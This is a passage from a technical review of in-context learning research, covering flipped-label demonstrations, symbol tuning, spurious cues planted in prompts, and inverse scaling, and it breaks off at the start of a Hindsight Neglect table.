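It isn't clear that all instruction tuning has this effect. The strongest flipping for which Jerry Wei and colleagues gave figures came from text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned model in the InstructGPT family that followed flipped labels most of the time. They did not compare InstructGPT with GPT-3 because they could not establish that further training was the only difference between the two, so their conclusion about instruction tuning comes from models tuned with Google's recipe.

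### Symbol tuning

If meaningful labels let a model do a task without using the demonstrations, then training it with meaningless labels should make it use the demonstrations more. Wei, Hou and colleagues tested this idea, which they call symbol tuning, on Flan-PaLM. They built prompts from 22 classification datasets, removed the instructions, and replaced the labels with symbols from a set of about 30,000 integers, words and character strings. Each prompt had 2 to 10 demonstrations per class. They then tested the models on 11 new datasets, using symbols that had not appeared in training.

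The table gives average accuracy before and after symbol tuning. Random guessing would score 42.4%.

| Flan-PaLM parameters | Instruction and meaningful labels | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 63.9% → 57.6% | 44.2% → 52.8% |
| 62 billion | 74.3% → 75.5% | 50.5% → 60.3% |
| 540 billion | 82.2% → 84.4% | 58.1% → 63.6% |

All three models improved when they had only the demonstrations to work from, but the smallest model lost more than six points on ordinary prompts, possibly because it overfitted to arbitrary labels and relied less on its prior knowledge. Symbol tuning also helped on non-classification tasks that require working out how one list of numbers turns into another. Average accuracy on these tasks rose by 18.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 3.6 for the 540-billion-parameter one, although the tuning data contained no such problems. This suggests that symbol tuning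 taught the models something about inferring rules, not just repeating unfamiliar labels.

In the flipped-label experiment, Wei, Hou and colleagues also flipped the test labels, so a high score means that the model followed the demonstrations. Symbol tuning raised the average score by 26.5 points at 8 billion parameters, 33.7 at 62 billion and 34.0 at 540 billion. But the instruction-tuned models had started far below chance, and even after these gains the average was not significantly above chance. By the formula given earlier, a score near chance means that about half of the answers follow the flipped rule. On three datasets, including Subj, the symbol-tuned models did clearly better than chance. The tuning data contained no flipped labels, so this partial success came from the models treating familiar words more like arbitrary symbols.

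*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) reports one task on which training on the flipped version worked better than prompting alone. The task, Navigate, asks whether a series of steps returns a walker to the starting point, and in the flipped version "Yes" means that it doesn't. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2 did very poorly with prompting alone. It did much better after fine-tuning on single examples, and better still after fine-tuning on few-shot prompts built from the same examples.

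With fewer than ten examples, fine-tuning on single examples left the model close to guessing, which gave it an apparent advantage over the methods that used demonstrations. Those methods already solved the navigation problem but answered with the usual "Yes" and "No", so they scored below chance on the flipped test. A model can therefore understand the problem and still score low. Adding an explicit warning that all answers were reversed further improved both fine-tuned models. Bornschein and colleagues included the warning in both training and testing, so their result doesn't show how much it would help an unmodified model.

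### How many flipped demonstrations it takes

Researchers disagree about whether enough demonstrations can always overcome the semantic prior. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) found that models do learn from the pairing of inputs and labels, but argued that demonstrations cannot fully overcome preferences from pretraining. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) used far longer prompts and concluded that many demonstrations can override pretraining biases where a few cannot.

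Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, provide a formula that shows what is at stake. They treat the model as weighing two rules, the usual one and the demonstrated one. If $N$ is the number of demonstrations, the log-odds in favor of the demonstrated rule are

$$\log \frac{P(\text{demonstrated rule})}{P(\text{usual rule})} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

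The constant $b$ represents the model's initial leaning, and is negative when the semantic prior opposes the demonstrations. The constant $\gamma$ measures the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$ makes each additional demonstration count for less than the one before. Converting log-odds to a probability produces an S-shaped curve. The two rules are equally likely when

$$N^{*} = \left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

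For example, with the invented values $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the probability of the flipped rule is 12% after 4 demonstrations, 24% after 8, 50% after 16 and 98% after 64. An experiment that stopped at 8 would suggest that the model resists flipped labels, although it would follow them almost every time after 64.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on prompts that lead a model to adopt a persona, but they also ran a flipped-label task from Agarwal and colleagues. The task uses sentences from financial news and rotates the labels "Positive", "Neutral" and "Negative", so that each word takes on the meaning of another. Their experiments used up to 128 demonstrations. Llama-3.1-8B needed substantially more demonstrations to learn the rotated labels than to adopt a persona, but it did learn them. An 8-billion-parameter model can therefore override the usual meanings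 of label words, which contradicts the simple claim that only very large models can.

The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the model's behavior on this task. That figure reflects the effects of both demonstrations and activation steering, in which Bigelow and colleagues changed the model's initial leaning by adding a vector to its internal state. They tested the formula on steering strengths they hadn't used to fit it, but not on prompts longer than those they had used. They also fitted the formula to averages over 100 random prompts. These averages would rise smoothly even if the model's answer switched abruptly at different points for different prompts, so the curve doesn't show that the answer changes gradually for any one prompt.

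The formula has no ceiling below 100%, so it implies that a model with a positive $\gamma$ will eventually follow the demonstrated rule. Kossen and colleagues' claim implies that there is such a ceiling, at least for some models and tasks. Only experiments that continue until accuracy stops changing can settle this, and many studies stop much sooner.

Larger models may need fewer demonstrations before they follow them. In the persona tests, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 matched the demonstrated persona after a few examples, in many cases sooner than the smaller models. Bigelow and colleagues did not report flipped-label results for that model. If the persona result carries over to flipped labels, the difference Jerry Wei and colleagues found between large and small models at 32 demonstrations could arise because small models switch to the flipped labels in a similar way but need more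 demonstrations, rather than because they cannot switch at all.

### Why an "override rate" of zero is not a finding

Krishna Kumar reached the opposite conclusion in *Semantic Anchors*, a study of eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and prompts of up to eight demonstrations. Its central result is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for every model and task. The measure counts answers under flipped demonstrations that satisfy

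$$\hat{y}(x) = y^{*}(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{y}(x) = \phi(y^{*}(x)),$$

where $y^{*}$ is the true label and $\phi$ swaps it for another. No answer can meet both conditions, because $\phi$ always changes the label. A model that followed the flipped rule perfectly would still score zero, as would one that ignored it completely.

The accuracies in the same study are more useful. The table shows $f$, calculated from them using the formula, for the study's two sentiment datasets, each with eight demonstrations. The Gemma 3 models are all instruction-tuned.

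| Model | SST-2, correct → flipped | Share $f$ | IMDB, correct → flipped | Share $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 91.9% → 37.4% | 0.65 | 92.2% → 41.1% | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 92.5% → 47.4% | 0.53 | 93.7% → 48.4% | 0.52 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 84.2% → 66.9% | 0.25 | 83.2% → 59.2% | 0.36 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90.7% → 81.6% | 0.11 | 92.2% → 81.1% | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 93.1% → 63.0% | 0.35 | 95.0% → 57.4% | 0.42 |

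The base Llama model scored well below chance on both datasets, so it followed the flipped labels more often than not. The instruction-tuned version followed them less, which agrees with the Flan-PaLM result, but the difference is modest and reverses on MRPC, one of the study's two paraphrase tasks. Within the Gemma family, the 4-billion-parameter model followed the flipped labels least and the 12-billion-parameter model most. On these datasets, model size within that range doesn't predict in any simple way how often a model follows flipped labels.

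The number of demonstrations had a much clearer effect. For the base Llama model on SST-2, $f$ was 0.06 with one demonstration, 0.08 with two, 0.30 with four and 0.65 with eight. These values resemble the early and middle parts of the S-shaped curve and show no sign of levelling off by eight demonstrations. Jerry Wei and colleagues used four times as many demonstrations, so the two studies mostly sampled different parts of the curve.

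Krishna Kumar's prompts also contained an instruction to classify the sentiment of a review as "POS" or "NEG", which contradicted flipped demonstrations that labeled favorable reviews "NEG". A model that kept to the labels' ordinary meaning could have been following the instruction. Jerry Wei and colleagues avoided this conflict by using a bare "Input" and "Output" template. The IMDB figures need extra caution because prompts longer than 2,048 tokens were cut from the beginning, so eight long reviews could push out the instruction and the first demonstrations.

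Tasks with more than two labels help to distinguish following the flipped labels from confusion. On AG News, the study rotated the four topic labels, so that world news articles were labeled "sports", sports articles were labeled "business", and so on. The instruction-tuned Llama model gave the true label for 43.9% of the articles and the rotated label for 20.8%. The remaining 35.3% of its answers matched neither, compared with an error rate of 14.4% when the demonstrations were correct. Much of the lost accuracy on this task therefore came from confusion rather than from following the rotated labels.

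In a two-class task, the same confusion would be invisible, because every wrong answer matches the flipped label, so values of $f$ near 0.5 may include many answers that the model gave more or less at random. This also limits what we can conclude about label semantics. The study shows that eight contradictory demonstrations often disrupt a small model without cleanly teaching it the reversed rule, but not that such models are unable to learn it.

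### Models without the usual attention layers

The ability to pick up flipped labels doesn't depend entirely on the transformer architecture. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, compared transformers of about a billion parameters with state space models, which carry information forward in a running internal state instead of attending to each earlier token. They also tested hybrids of the two. They consistently replaced each correct label with a wrong one in both the demonstrations and the test set, in tasks such as hate speech and sentiment classification.

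All of the models did better with flipped demonstrations than with none, and transformers gained the most as the number of demonstrations increased. Wang, Tse and Zhu conclude that every architecture learned the new associations, but a model can also improve in this setting by guessing. A model that is right 75% of the time on a two-class task without demonstrations scores 25% against flipped labels. If the demonstrations merely confuse it into guessing, its score doubles to 50% although it has learned no new mapping. An improvement therefore shows that the demonstrations weakened the model's usual answers, but only a score above chance would show that it had adopted the flipped rule.

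One result does suggest that these models were sensitive to the labels. Two of them, Mamba2 and the hybrid Zamba2, gained little from correct demonstrations but lost a lot when every demonstrated label was wrong and the test still used the true answers. The small gains alone might have suggested that they ignored the demonstrations.

### Where false demonstrations change the answer

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, studied where in a model's layers incorrect demonstrations take effect. They read off an answer from each layer as if the model had stopped there. In the early layers, correct and incorrect demonstrations led to similar answers. Beyond a certain layer, the answers diverged sharply, and accuracy with incorrect demonstrations then fell over later layers.

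They traced part of the fall to attention heads in the late layers that attend to earlier demonstrations and copy their false labels. Disabling those heads reduced the harm. These "false induction heads" resemble the copying heads described earlier.

This pattern has two possible explanations. The model may form a sound answer and then replace it with a wrong one by copying. Or it may first work out what the input means and then choose the label that the prompt assigns to that meaning, which would be a sensible way to apply a reversed rule. Gemma-2's behavior on Navigate is consistent with the second explanation, since the model solved the underlying problem before it learned which label to give the answer. Both explanations predict a late change, so the layer at which an answer changes can't distinguish them.

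### Inference or suggestibility

Jerry Wei and colleagues present following flipped labels as a form of symbolic reasoning, whereas Halawi and colleagues study imitating false demonstrations as a source of harm. They differ largely in what they assume the prompt's author wanted. The same prompt could result from a company deliberately using "negative" for favorable reviews or from an annotator mixing up two columns. In the first case the model should follow the demonstrations, but in the second the author probably wants the true labels.

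Even so, a reader reasoning about probabilities should usually favor the flipped rule after a few consistent examples. Suppose that one prompt in a thousand reverses its labels on purpose and that, in all the others, each label has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. Two reversed labels are then still more likely to be accidental, but after three, the odds are about eight to one in favor of deliberate reversal. By this standard, a model that keeps to its semantic prior after 32 reversed labels is failing to use strong evidence, and the larger models' behavior looks like better inference. The calculation changes if mistakes tend to cluster, as they would with swapped columns, or if an instruction states the usual meaning of the labels.

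Partial flipping could show whether a model reasons in this way or just copies labels from similar demonstrations, which consistent flipping can't. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a model that infers the rule should treat them as mistakes and keep its accuracy of, say, 90%. A model that copies the label of one similar demonstration would fall to about 70%, because it would copy a wrong label a quarter of the time. As the share of flipped labels passes one half, the first model should switch rules quite suddenly, while the second model's accuracy should fall steadily. The test needs results for individual prompts, because averaging many sudden switches at slightly different points also produces a steady decline.

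Current evidence suggests that models do some genuine inference from demonstrations, especially the larger InstructGPT models' ability to carry a "foo" and "bar" mapping from one review collection to another. There is less evidence for newer and larger models. The flipped-label tests from 2025 and 2026 described here used models of at most 27 billion parameters, and the comparison across PaLM's sizes dates from 2023. Flipped labels also create an unusually clear conflict, because every demonstration supports the same reversal of a familiar rule. These tests don't show what a model does when the intended task and an irrelevant feature both fit the demonstrations perfectly.

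## From 2023: features planted in the demonstrations

In 2023, two groups wrote prompts in which the intended task and an irrelevant feature explained the labels equally well, then tested models on inputs where the two disagree. Tang, Kong and colleagues planted words and sentences in the demonstrations for *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*. They concluded that models exploit such features and that larger models do so more. Si and colleagues, whose film and restaurant reviews appear in the first section, relied on features that occur naturally in text and found that GPT-3 models mostly went by sentiment. (Later sections cover two related patterns: Hindsight Neglect, where good decisions in the demonstrations always turn out well, and demonstrations whose answer is always the same letter.)

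### Planting a trigger

Tang and colleagues call the planted feature a trigger. They choose a target label, say Positive, and add the trigger to the demonstrations that have this label. If the trigger is the sentence "This is a shortcut.", the demonstrations from the first section become:

```
Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative
Input: Beautiful film. This is a shortcut. Sentiment: Positive
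```

Both sentiment and the presence of the extra sentence predict the labels in the demonstrations. The anti-shortcut test adds the same sentence to inputs whose true label is not the target, such as "Dull plot. This is a shortcut." A model answers Negative if it relies on sentiment and Positive if it relies on the added sentence. The test measures how much accuracy drops compared with the original prompts and test inputs.

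The main experiments used four demonstrations, with the trigger at the end of the text. The models were two versions of GPT-2 and four of Meta's OPT, with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. Three datasets contain film or product reviews (SST-2, MR and CR), and a fourth, OLID, contains social media posts labeled as offensive or not. To reduce noise, Tang and colleagues averaged over the ten prompts that did best on validation data. Besides the sentence, they used a single common word as a trigger. (The paper gives this word as "water" in describing the set-up and as "movie" in reporting the results.)

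They ran two controls to check whether the extra text lowered accuracy simply by making the reviews harder to read. Accuracy fell sharply only when the trigger was in both the demonstrations and the test inputs. Putting it only in the test inputs changed accuracy by less than 4 points, and putting it only in the demonstrations changed it by less than 5 according to the paper's text, though the table includes one gain of 6.4.

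The second control also suggests that the models were still judging sentiment and that the trigger added support for one label when it appeared, much like the planted word in the calibration section's invented example. A model that followed only the trigger rule would give every clean input the non-target label, because none of them contains the trigger, and would score about 50%. The OPT models lost at most 4.9 points in this condition.

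### Whether larger models lose more

The table averages the OPT results over the three review datasets.

| OPT parameters | Original accuracy | Loss with word trigger | Loss with sentence trigger | Accuracy left with sentence trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 87.8% | 9.9 points | 29.7 points | 58.1% |
| 2.7 billion | 85.3% | 6.1 points | 34.4 points | 50.9% |
| 6.7 billion | 90.0% | 8.8 points | 31.0 points | 59.1% |
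| 13 billion | 93.3% | 20.2 points | 33.2 points | 60.2% |

With word triggers, the largest model lost at least twice as much accuracy as any other, but the loss didn't grow between 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. Sentence triggers show no trend. The largest model kept the highest accuracy because it had started higher. On product reviews it lost 34.6 points, while the three smaller models lost between 49 and 59. The offensive-post results fit the claim better, with word-trigger losses of 5.4, 3.5, 11.2 and 15.2 points from the smallest model to the largest.

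The paper's opening chart illustrates the trend on SST-2 with only the three larger OPT models, whose losses with word triggers rose from 0.8 to 8.5 to 20.6 points. The chart leaves out the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which lost 5.8 points.

Tang and colleagues also point to GPT-2, where word triggers lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 1.0 point on average and the larger model's by 33.7. But the smaller model scored only 50% to 52% on the original reviews. A model that gives every review the same label scores 50% on a balanced test with or without triggers, so the smaller model's steady score isn't evidence that it resists them. On product reviews, the sentence trigger lowered its accuracy from 52.4% to 9.9%, so even the smallest model in the study followed the trigger almost every time. With both kinds of trigger, the larger GPT-2 lost more accuracy on average than OPT-13B, a much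 larger model.

Tang and colleagues also tested information extraction. In film queries, they put the marker "##" around the director's name in the demonstrations and around an actor's name in the test query. A model that follows the marker returns the actor instead of the director. In a second dataset, the answer was a flight's departure date, and the marker surrounded a random word in the test request. Tang and colleagues report that larger models lost more here too, but OPT-13B lost less than OPT-1.3B in all four comparisons, with average losses of 5.5 and 9.2 points respectively.

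This evidence supports only the claim that OPT-13B was unusually sensitive to a planted word in short classification prompts, which is narrower than the paper's claim. Song and colleagues' survey still cites the study as part of the evidence that larger models are more prone to shortcuts.

### What makes a trigger effective

Triggers hurt performance most at the end of the text and least at random positions. The end is next to the label, so this could be another form of the recency effect. A fixed position may also make the pattern easier to match, and Tang and colleagues attribute the smaller losses in information extraction to the lack of one. Among short triggers, common words, rare words, letters and symbols had similar effects. Repeating a trigger word up to eight times increased the loss.

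Writing style also worked as a trigger. When the demonstrations with one label imitated Shakespeare or the Bible, accuracy on the anti-shortcut test fell noticeably. A difference in style is a more realistic risk than a stray sentence about shortcuts, because someone who collects each class of examples from a different source could easily introduce one without noticing.

The strangest result is that, in prompts with eight demonstrations, putting the trigger in one caused a larger loss than putting it in four. Four consistent examples should be stronger evidence for a rule than one, and when only one example contains the trigger, others have the target label without it.

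Copying could explain part of this. Zhao, Fu and colleagues proposed that models may copy the label of a demonstration that resembles the test input, and a test input that ends with "This is a shortcut." closely resembles a demonstration with the same ending. One such match might be enough to change the answer. But four matches would all favor the same label, so copying doesn't explain why four did less harm than one.

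Increasing the number of demonstrations from two to eight generally reduced the loss. Changing the template didn't reduce it, and neither did choosing demonstrations that gave high accuracy on ordinary validation data. A prompt can therefore give high accuracy on such data and still contain a harmful cue.

Tang and colleagues looked for triggers by masking one word of the prompt at a time and measuring how much the model's answers changed. Trigger words received high importance scores. A high score doesn't establish that a word is spurious, since an informative word would also score highly, but the scores give the prompt writer a short list of words to check.

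### Which feature wins when both fit

Si and colleagues took one feature from each dataset's original task, such as sentiment or whether one sentence follows from another. The second feature was usually simpler, such as length, final punctuation, capitalized words or a particular word. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations, eight per label, and both features matched the label in every one. The labels were "1" and "0", so they gave no hint about the task. Si and colleagues also calibrated the answers for label bias.

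In the 1,200 test inputs, the two features always predicted different labels. For a feature $h$, the measure is the share of answers that agree with it:

$$h\text{-accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|} \sum_{x \in D_{\text{test}}} \mathbb{1}[f(x) = h(x)].$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's answer, $h(x)$ is the label the feature predicts, and the bracket is 1 when they match. Every answer agrees with exactly one of the two features, so the two scores add up to 100%.

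The study compared the base GPT-3 model davinci with text-davinci-002, which had different pretraining data and further instruction tuning. The table shows the share of answers that followed the dataset's original task. "Word overlap" means whether every word of one text also appears in the other.

| Original task and competing feature | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment or final punctuation | 98.3% | 99.1% |
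| Sentiment or a particular word ("food" or "nice") | 95.5% | 97.8% |
| Sentiment or type of review (film or restaurant) | 56.1% | 92.4% |
| Entailment or genre | 11.5% | 65.9% |
| Entailment or word overlap | 30.5% | 60.8% |
| Answer to a yes-or-no question or word overlap | 41.1% | 71.3% |
| Toxicity, average over several features | 45.8% | 45.9% |

On reviews, both models nearly always labeled by sentiment rather than surface features. But on pairs of texts, davinci tended to follow the simpler feature, while text-davinci-002 tended to follow the meaning. Davinci may have done this because it couldn't recognize entailment, which would leave it only the other feature to follow. In Jerry Wei and colleagues' experiments, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on entailment, even with correct labels.

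Scores near 50%, as on toxicity, are ambiguous for the same reason. They could mean the model used both features about equally or used neither. When Si and colleagues changed half of the demonstrations so that only toxicity explained all the labels, the share of predictions following toxicity rose to just 51.1% for davinci and 57.5% for text-davinci-002. Both models probably had trouble recognizing what the annotators considered toxic.

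It's also unclear whether text-davinci-002 was better at inferring what a prompt's author wanted, since these prompts contained no information about that and classifying by genre would have been an equally valid task. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have exposed the model to similar tasks, in which case it favored the usual label because it was familiar.

### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

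A drop in accuracy shows whether a cue can override meaning at all, while h-accuracy shows which feature the model follows in most of its answers. In an anti-shortcut test, the trigger and the sentiment point to different labels, so accuracy is also the share of answers that follow sentiment. OPT-13B lost 33 points to the sentence trigger, but 60% of its answers still followed sentiment, which is a weak preference for sentiment by Si and colleagues' measure.

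The results still differ when the competing feature is a particular word. OPT-13B followed sentiment in 73% of its answers, and the GPT-3 models in over 95%. This may be because Si and colleagues used larger models and four times as many demonstrations, since Tang and colleagues found that more demonstrations reduced the loss. The labels can't explain the gap, because "Positive" and "Negative" should have made OPT-13B more likely to use sentiment than GPT-3, whose labels were bare numbers.

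Position isn't a sufficient explanation either. A review's final punctuation mark is as close to the label as a trigger placed at the end, yet it had almost no effect on GPT-3's predictions. Perhaps an out-of-place word or sentence is easier to match than a punctuation mark common in ordinary reviews. Neither study tested its features on the other's models, so the separate contributions of model, prompt length and type of cue remain unknown.

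### Telling the model which feature to use

Si and colleagues tried four ways of indicating the intended feature:

- *Label words* name its values, for example "short" and "long" in place of 1 and 0.
- An *instruction* at the start of the prompt describes the task.
- *Explanations* add a fixed sentence to each demonstration, stating its value for the intended feature and the resulting label.
- *Disambiguating examples* replace half of the demonstrations with ones in which the features disagree and the label follows the intended one.

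The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of answers that followed the intended feature. The figures for the original task leave out sentiment, which the models already followed.

| Change to the prompt | Original task: davinci | Original task: text-davinci-002 | Other feature: davinci | Other feature: text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting share) | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
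| Label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Disambiguating examples | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

Instructions did almost nothing for davinci but were the best way to steer text-davinci-002 towards the original task. They are also the easiest remedy to apply, because the prompt's author only has to describe the task, whereas writing disambiguating examples requires knowing which cue to rule out. When word overlap competed with entailment, disambiguating examples raised the share of davinci's answers that followed entailment from 30.5% to 54.9%, and the instruction raised it to 37.9%. For text-davinci-002, the share rose from 60.8% to 73.1% with the examples and to 70.9% with the instruction. With either remedy, more than a quarter of each model's answers still followed overlap.

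Strong preferences were much harder to change. Si and colleagues tried to make models classify by final punctuation instead of sentiment. In eight of the sixteen demonstrations, the label contradicted the sentiment, so only punctuation fit them all. Text-davinci-002 still followed sentiment in 98.0% of its answers, and davinci did so in 73.1%. With the same kind of change, both models classified more than 99% of reviews by whether they were about films or restaurants. Demonstrations that only one rule fits may have no effect if the model rarely treats the feature behind that rule as something to classify by. Explanations worked better for punctuation, bringing text-davinci-002 close to an even split between punctuation and sentiment.

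Averaged over all the features that competed with sentiment, davinci followed the intended feature in 53.6% of its answers with disambiguating examples and 8.7% with instructions. For text-davinci-002, the shares were 39.6% and 38.9%. The base model, davinci, thus responded more to demonstrations and less to instructions than the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002, which fits the earlier finding that Flan-PaLM followed flipped labels less than PaLM.

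A prompt writer who knows the cue can also hide it. Song and colleagues describe methods that mask suspicious words or replace names with placeholders. But they point out that most studies assume someone has already identified the shortcut, which may not be true for a new task.

### Changing the cue in the test input

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing the test input rather than the model. A second model rewrites the input so that the shortcut has a different value, and the method takes a weighted average of the predictions across the rewritten versions. The method was developed for shortcuts from training data, but the same approach could apply to a feature planted in a prompt.

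The invented example from the section on calibration shows why this might work where a fixed correction can't. A negative review with a planted word and a positive review without it both scored 1.3. Removing the word from the negative review lowers its score by 2, to −0.7, and adding it to the positive one raises its score to 3.3. The original and edited scores average 0.3 for the negative review and 2.3 for the positive one. Each average is the contribution of the review's meaning plus 1.5, so subtracting 1.5 gives the right label for both.

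Real cues may not add a constant amount, and an edit could change the meaning of the review. Matton and colleagues prove that some weighted average of this kind gives the best predictor that doesn't depend on the shortcut, but its weights depend on the training distribution and, in general, can't be determined from the trained model and unlabeled test inputs alone. Their combined method, which selects among several versions, did better than other test-time methods and came close to models fine-tuned on data without the correlation.

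### When the cue is a concept

A topic can appear in many different words, unlike a planted word or sentence, which looks the same every time. *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on concepts such as food, price and music. In a biased prompt, the four demonstrations that mentioned the concept all had one label, and the four that didn't had the opposite label. A balanced prompt removed this correlation. ChatGPT identified the concepts in most of the datasets, and on one set with human annotations, its answers matched them 90.4% of the time.

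For a two-class task, they measured bias as

$$\text{Bias} = \Delta_1 - \Delta_0,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the accuracy on texts with true label $i$ that contain the concept, minus the accuracy on texts with the same label that don't. Suppose that a mention of food raises accuracy on positive reviews from 90% to 95% and lowers it on negative ones from 90% to 85%. The bias is then 5 − (−5) = 10 points towards Positive. Overall accuracy would show nothing, because the gain and the loss cancel on balanced data.

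Biased prompts had little effect. Bias shifted in the expected direction for most of the twelve concepts in reviews, but by only about a point on average. (The exact count is uncertain because the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which way some of the prompts were biased.) Accuracy on texts with the concept was 76.8% with balanced prompts and 76.4% with biased ones. By comparison, fine-tuning a much smaller model, DistilBERT, on biased data lowered its accuracy on such texts from 79.4% to 74.3%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a few demonstrations are too few to form a strong link between a concept and a label.

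If models mainly copy labels from demonstrations that look like the test input, a concept should also be a weaker cue than a fixed sentence, because a concept can appear as different words, such as "burgers" in a demonstration and "steak" in a test review. The two studies' models and prompts differ too much to test this directly.

Even with balanced prompts, mentions of style in shoe reviews shifted GPT-3.5's answers by 11.6 points, so the demonstrations can't have been the main source of the bias. Zhou and colleagues reduced bias in fine-tuned models by having ChatGPT add a concept to reviews with the rarer label. These edited reviews could also serve as disambiguating examples in a prompt, though the researchers didn't try this.

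### Training a model to ignore a spurious feature

In *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024) asked whether a transformer could be trained to ignore spurious features in its context. They trained an 80-million-parameter model from scratch, mostly on images, which a separate vision model first turned into 768 numbers each. In the Waterbirds dataset, the task is to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, but most photographs show waterbirds against water and landbirds against land. Harutyunyan and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

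The usual training method gives the model a sequence of labeled images and asks it to predict each label from what came before. The model memorized the task instead of using the sequence. Its worst-group accuracy was 87.0% with 4 labeled images in the context and 84.8% with 512. To prevent this, Harutyunyan and colleagues rearranged the 768 numbers representing each image differently for each sequence, so that the model had to use the examples to work out how images map to labels.

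They also had to discourage the model from using the background. After each labeled image they inserted a query image from a balanced set, in which the background gives no information about the bird. If $q_i$ is the query after $i$ labeled examples, $y_{q_i}$ its true label and $\hat{y}_i$ the model's prediction, training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{CE}(y_{q_i}, \hat{y}_i).$$

Cross-entropy (CE) penalizes the model for giving the true label a low probability. The attention pattern prevents later tokens from attending to the queries, so the queries don't become extra examples. The background therefore predicts the label in the model's context, but training rewards the model only for answers that are still correct when the background doesn't predict the label.

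The benefit was clearest on a harder version of Waterbirds with a strong artificial background signal. With 512 examples, the balanced queries raised worst-group accuracy from 77.5% to 90.2%. GroupDRO, an established method that trains a classifier to do well on the group where it performs worst, reached 86.9%.

With only 16 examples, the transformer scored 75.9%, while the conventional methods scored below 4%. A context that short contains few, if any, birds on an unusual background. The model must therefore have learned during training which feature to ignore. Further tests support this. When Harutyunyan and colleagues trained the model on ordinary Waterbirds and tested it on the harder version, it got every bird on the usual background right and every other bird wrong.

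More varied training helped only up to a point. Each training task used a pair of species from the iNaturalist collection, with a spurious feature created by giving a minority of the images in one class part of the other's numerical description. On new species, the best version was right on 99.1% of the images that broke the correlation. With 256 examples, it also reached 92.2% on ordinary Waterbirds, a dataset it had never trained on, but it scored 2.3% on the harder version. As the artificial background was gradually strengthened, the learned method worked until that signal reached about 40% of the average size of the image's numerical description.

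This best version also received a label for the spurious feature in every example. Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that such labels are generally necessary when all the data come from one source, because nothing else identifies which feature is spurious. They ran a similar experiment on entailment, with negation words as the cue, and the balanced queries again reduced reliance on those words. But they tested few model sizes and note that larger models might behave differently.

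### Evidence from newer models

None of these tests used a language model newer than GPT-3.5, and recent work on related cues gives only indirect evidence about current models. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used actors' names in film reviews as cues and found attention heads that push the model towards a label before it has processed the whole review. Disabling those heads reduced the names' effect, which suggests that a remedy could target the cue's path through the model, provided that the model doesn't also need those heads for other purposes.

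*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) tests newer models, including GPT-4o and Llama-4, but no reasoning models. It studies links between sentence structure and subject matter that models learn in training, rather than patterns in demonstrations. GPT-4o and Llama-4 did worse when familiar sentence structures appeared with different subject matter, but the paper calls these results speculative because it couldn't confirm that the models had trained on the data containing the correlation.

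## From 2023: inverse scaling and theories of why size matters

Tang and colleagues claim that larger models lose more accuracy to planted cues. This would be a case of inverse scaling, in which models get worse at a task as they get better at predicting text. Most abilities improve with more parameters and training data. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report on the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that paid for examples. One of the winning tasks, Hindsight Neglect, has a spurious cue in its demonstrations, and researchers have since tested much larger models on it.

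### The contest

Entrants submitted sets of at least 300 test items, with results from GPT-3 models of different sizes. The organizers ran the items on Anthropic and DeepMind models that entrants couldn't access, so that a task tuned to the quirks of GPT-3 would not win. They measured size mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of data. They also had crowd workers check a sample of the answers, because marking right answers as wrong can produce inverse scaling.

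Of the contest's 99 submissions, 11 won third prizes and none won a first or second prize, in particular because the entries didn't sufficiently demonstrate real-world harm. McKenzie and colleagues attribute the 11 results to four causes. In some tasks, the prompt conflicts with what the model has memorized, for example by redefining π as 462. In one task, models seem to imitate a common human logical error. In others, an easier question resembles the intended one. The fourth cause, correct demonstrations that also fit a wrong rule, applies to only two tasks, Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra.

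### A bad bet that pays off

Each Hindsight Neglect item describes a bet, says how it turned out, and asks whether the person made the right decision. The intended answer depends on the bet's expected value, which is what it would pay on average:

$$\text{expected value} = P(\text{win}) \times \text{winnings} - P(\text{loss}) \times \text{loss}.$$

The prompt contains ten demonstrations. The table shows two of them and a test item.

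| Item | Possible loss | Possible win | Expected value | Outcome | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
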